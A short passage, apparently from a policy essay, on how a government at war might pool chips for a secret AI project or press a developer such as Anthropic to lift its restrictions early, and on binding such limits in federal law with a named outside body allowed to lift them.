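In a war, a government could pool chips for a secret project that no company's promises covered. It could also ask a developer to go beyond a limit sooner than planned, as the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude. A company could more easily refuse if federal law set the limit and allowed only a named outside body to lift it, for a fixed period and with published reasons.
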